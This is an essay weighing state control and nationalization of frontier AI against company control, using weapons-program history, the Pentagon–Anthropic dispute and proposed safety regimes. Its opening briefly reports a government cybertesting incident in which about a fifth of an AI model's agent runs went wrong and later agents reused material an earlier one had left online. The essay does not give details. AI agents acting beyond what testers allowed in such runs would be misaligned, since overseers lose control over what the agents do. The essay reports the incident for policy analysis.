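These delays are much shorter than the 19-year median for hidden failures in weapons and disease programs, but this table, too, leaves out anything still secret. AISI, a state institute, was quicker than Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that governments are more open than companies, because AISI's incident set off an alarm and the institute had only 122 runs to review. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed the January case, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. AISI's work was also public to begin with, so its candor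 is little evidence of how a secret military program would behave.

The British test and Anthropic's October report also do not show how often models misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, as having gone wrong. But the filters were off and some of the instructions were faulty. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. The cases do show that such failures can happen to a government institute and to a company, and that both can miss them for days or months.

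Both holders arranged for METR, an independent research group, to examine their incidents. AISI depends on companies to let it test new models before release. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI included the model in its follow-up experiments, but only after its release.

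## Arguments for and against state control of frontier AI, in light of the record

Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without a British government test because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on companies' cooperation. If the government nationalized a company, taking ownership or direct control of it or its key assets, it would already have the model and would no longer need the company's cooperation to test it.

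A government can also gain a lot of control without owning anything. The Cairo Review thinks a sudden American takeover is unlikely and expects Washington to move in stages:

- *Visibility.* Companies report on their models, computing clusters and incidents.
- *Conditional permission.* Officials have a say in who may use a risky model and whether its developer may release the weights.
- *Operational integration.* Companies develop some models in secure facilities for defense and intelligence agencies, which come to depend on them.
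- *Takeover.* The government considers this only if the other measures fail or after a crisis.

The government has begun to oversee frontier models it doesn't own. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to new models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it believed that people could get around the model's safeguards, but it gave no evidence or specifics. Officials could therefore hold back a model, but they had no settled procedure for deciding when they should.

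Other proposals concern money more than custody. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies, and Trump administration officials have discussed taking shares in them. Shares would not give the government custody of the model weights, but they would give it a financial interest in the companies' growth, which is awkward for a safety regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it promoted the nuclear industry while supervising NUMEC, the company that could not account for its uranium.

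### If AI is a weapon of mass destruction

The simplest argument for nationalization has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI is as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction.
2. Things that dangerous belong in the hands of the state.
3. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the hands of the state.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs" and argues that the government should take the companies without paying their owners. As evidence of the danger, he cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman treats this as permission to hurt up to 50. That reading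 is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, but he is right to be uneasy about a company helping to choose the threshold for its own products.

The danger from frontier AI is still mostly a forecast. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, while no frontier model has caused deaths on anything like that scale. But Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The Cairo Review argues that the company thereby conceded the main premise behind state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That premise is a good reason for special precautions, but it doesn't establish who should take them.

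The comparison with weapons of mass destruction supports state ownership of frontier AI less than it seems to. International treaties forbid their members to hold biological or chemical weapons at all, so the comparison could equally support a ban. States keep nuclear weapons, but in the United States contractors run the sites that make them. Private companies also work with deadly germs and toxic chemicals under government rules.

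State custody has worked best at preventing the theft of complete bombs, but guards can't count copies of a file the way they count bombs. A country that nationalized its AI companies would also not control similar models built by others. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders say Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind.

Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act might also let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that private companies could no longer train frontier models. That would have much the same effect as nationalization. Whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

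Schneier and Sanders make a case for state control that doesn't depend on AI being a weapon. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argue that the companies' products are useful to the public even if they never make enough money for investors. They propose that if the companies fail, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centers like water or electricity utilities. They expect the models to become more open, free of advertising and accountable to the public, and they think ending the rivalry would save resources now spent on duplicate training.

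Their condition had not been met a month later. Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Public ownership would not guarantee openness either. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian public agency, hid the plutonium injections because it feared lawsuits. A public AI laboratory might do better if it stayed out of military work, but that could be difficult. Reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

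Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also been open to the idea. In early 2026 he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. He added that nationalization didn't seem very likely and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and companies. He gives no reasons in the quoted remarks, so they are better evidence that a leading developer takes the idea seriously than that the idea is right.

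By the end of November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were instead proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The problem would be the same if a government laboratory built the AI.

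### If states can't be trusted

States hid accidents with the most dangerous things they held, and some deliberately harmed their own citizens. The argument against state control is that they would probably behave the same way with AI, so they should not have it.

The history of accidents and cover-ups is accurate but incomplete. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and international inspectors confirmed this. The prediction that officials would hide AI accidents is reasonable, because they would still fear lawsuits, embarrassment and falling behind a rival. How likely they are to do so depends on the state. Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for 13 years, while the British government took less than a day to name its own laboratory site as the suspected source of a foot-and-mouth outbreak.

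Opponents of nationalization often rely on economics instead. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Drawing especially on the history of communications technology, he warns of harm to speech and freedom as well as innovation. He would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

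Thierer's case is strong for ordinary products, because a bad product usually hurts only its maker and some of its customers. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because competition would produce more holders of that ability, and the least careful of them could do the damage. His preference for general rules also leaves room for strict safety law, so he and some supporters of conditional control may disagree less than his title suggests.

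Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, argues more directly from the weapons record, according to Slashdot. He draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists wanted a say in how the military would use the bomb, and officials pressured them to drop the demand. The example supports the conclusion that people who make a weapon may lose their say once a state has it, but not that states always abuse what they hold.

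None of this shows that AI should stay where it is. To reach that conclusion, opponents of state control also need to show that somebody else would be a better holder, and the obvious candidates all have problems:

- *Companies.* Their record with similar hazards includes Bhopal. Karpf argues that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, can't fully align his moral concerns with his financial interests, and points out that the concerns did not delay the company's share sale. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation as "a complete solution", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.
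- *An international body.* Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested a model like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear material that states and companies hold, so it is a better precedent for inspection than for custody.
- *Nobody.* Governments chose this for biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

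Leaving AI with companies also doesn't keep it away from the state, which can buy access or demand it. Private organizations didn't reliably protect people from harmful government programs either. MIT scientists fed radioactive food to boys at the Fernald school, and Quaker Oats helped pay for it. But a company that can refuse at least gives someone outside the government a say in the decision, and nationalization would remove that check.

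Supporters of nationalization also have to show that their preferred holder, a government, would handle frontier AI better than a strictly regulated company would. This is harder than showing that a government would do better than an unregulated company.

### If the state accepts conditions

Many proposals try to get the benefits of state power without the abuses. They assume that past failures came from particular weaknesses, such as poor inspection, and that governments can fix these permanently. The private disasters support the first assumption, because poorly inspected companies also failed badly. It is much more doubtful that the safeguards will last.

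Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should put AGI development into a single government project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject major steps such as training a new model. Staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power used for a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. People with safety objections could raise them anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them.

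For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast warnings also need to be checked against other evidence. During the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers needed separate sensor data to tell that the warnings were wrong.

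Amodei's plan leaves AI in private hands but gives the government much more power over it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlines five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes in more detail:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
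- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A much more capable model has to wait before it can help improve later ones. VandeHei and Allen put the wait at 60 to 90 days.
- The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Fable 5 restriction illustrates why that matters.

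David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This would be a serious objection to testing every small model, but Amodei's principles are about frontier models, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how a law would define them. Exempting small models would lower the cost, though safety advocates worry about models that people can download and strip of safeguards.

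Karpf has nearly the opposite complaint. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the independent monitoring Amodei proposed in September lacked this backing. The November plan partly addresses this by giving the government power to block models. For now, though, the arrangements are voluntary. On September 29 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino, 2026). By early December there was no new law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one professor Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

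The weapons record has precedents for the main conditions in these plans:

| Condition | Failure it answers | Has something similar lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors | Pollution at Rocky Flats, where the Energy Department resisted environmental law | Mixed: the chemical weapons inspectorate still works, but the US nuclear safety board has lost access |
| Incident reporting | Concealment of the plutonium injections | Poorly: the Pentagon has added nothing to its public list of weapons accidents since 1980 |
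| Protected dissent | Frits Veerman's dismissal after he warned about A.Q. Khan | Unclear: workers can still complain to the US safety board, but it can't order a remedy |
| Limits on use | The Soviet germ weapons program | Mixed: coded locks have lasted since the 1960s, but civilian custody of most American bombs ended within 15 years |

The coded locks on nuclear weapons survived even though the armed services resented them. A lock is part of the weapon, so it keeps working when a new commander dislikes the policy. Promises have been much easier to drop. The Atomic Energy Commission set consent rules in 1947, but they did not protect Elmer Allen three months later, because the doctors checked their own compliance.

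AI has no good counterpart yet to the coded locks on nuclear weapons, so a state that took over frontier AI would have to rely mostly on inspectors, reports and promises, which have a worse record than those locks.

Careful legal design could help keep a government AI project from running without oversight. Four of the five seats on the nuclear safety board are empty, yet the weapons plants have kept working. If Congress required a board's approval before the project could train a new model, empty seats would stop the project. The president would then have a reason to fill them, though perhaps with friendly members. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a similar check on the government's use of AI, giving Congress a say over major deployments much as the Senate has over senior appointments. LawAI's reason is that soldiers and civil servants, who have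 values of their own, now act as a check on a president, and AI could replace them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US military had to decide whether to accept limits on an AI system it was already using. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted to be free to put it to any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, gives most of the sequence:

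- *January.* Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts.
- *February 24.* He meets Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refuses on February 26.
- *March 3.* Hegseth formally declares that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk.
- *March 6.* The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
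- *September 25.* A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the decision by two votes to one.
- *October 13.* Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, according to Slashdot.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic replied that the majority's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complained that Secretary Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

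In its petition, Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

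The Pentagon's argument about authority was reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and nobody would let the company that builds a bomb decide when the president may use it. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only if someone outside the government can discover a violation and act on it. Uranium miners knew who had harmed them, yet a judge ruled in 1984 that they could not sue, and people under secret surveillance might never know they had a case.

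The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon won't let a supplier set limits on how it uses AI. It is weaker evidence about limits set by Congress, since the Pentagon, in asking for "any lawful use", at least accepts the law as a boundary. Torrone says the Pentagon then offered OpenAI a contract with "the same red lines, just worded differently". If he is right, officials may have objected more to Anthropic's insistence on a veto than to the restrictions.

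Anthropic lost government business when it refused the government's request, but it kept its model and could sue. If the director of a nationalized laboratory refused the same request, the government could appoint a new director the next day.
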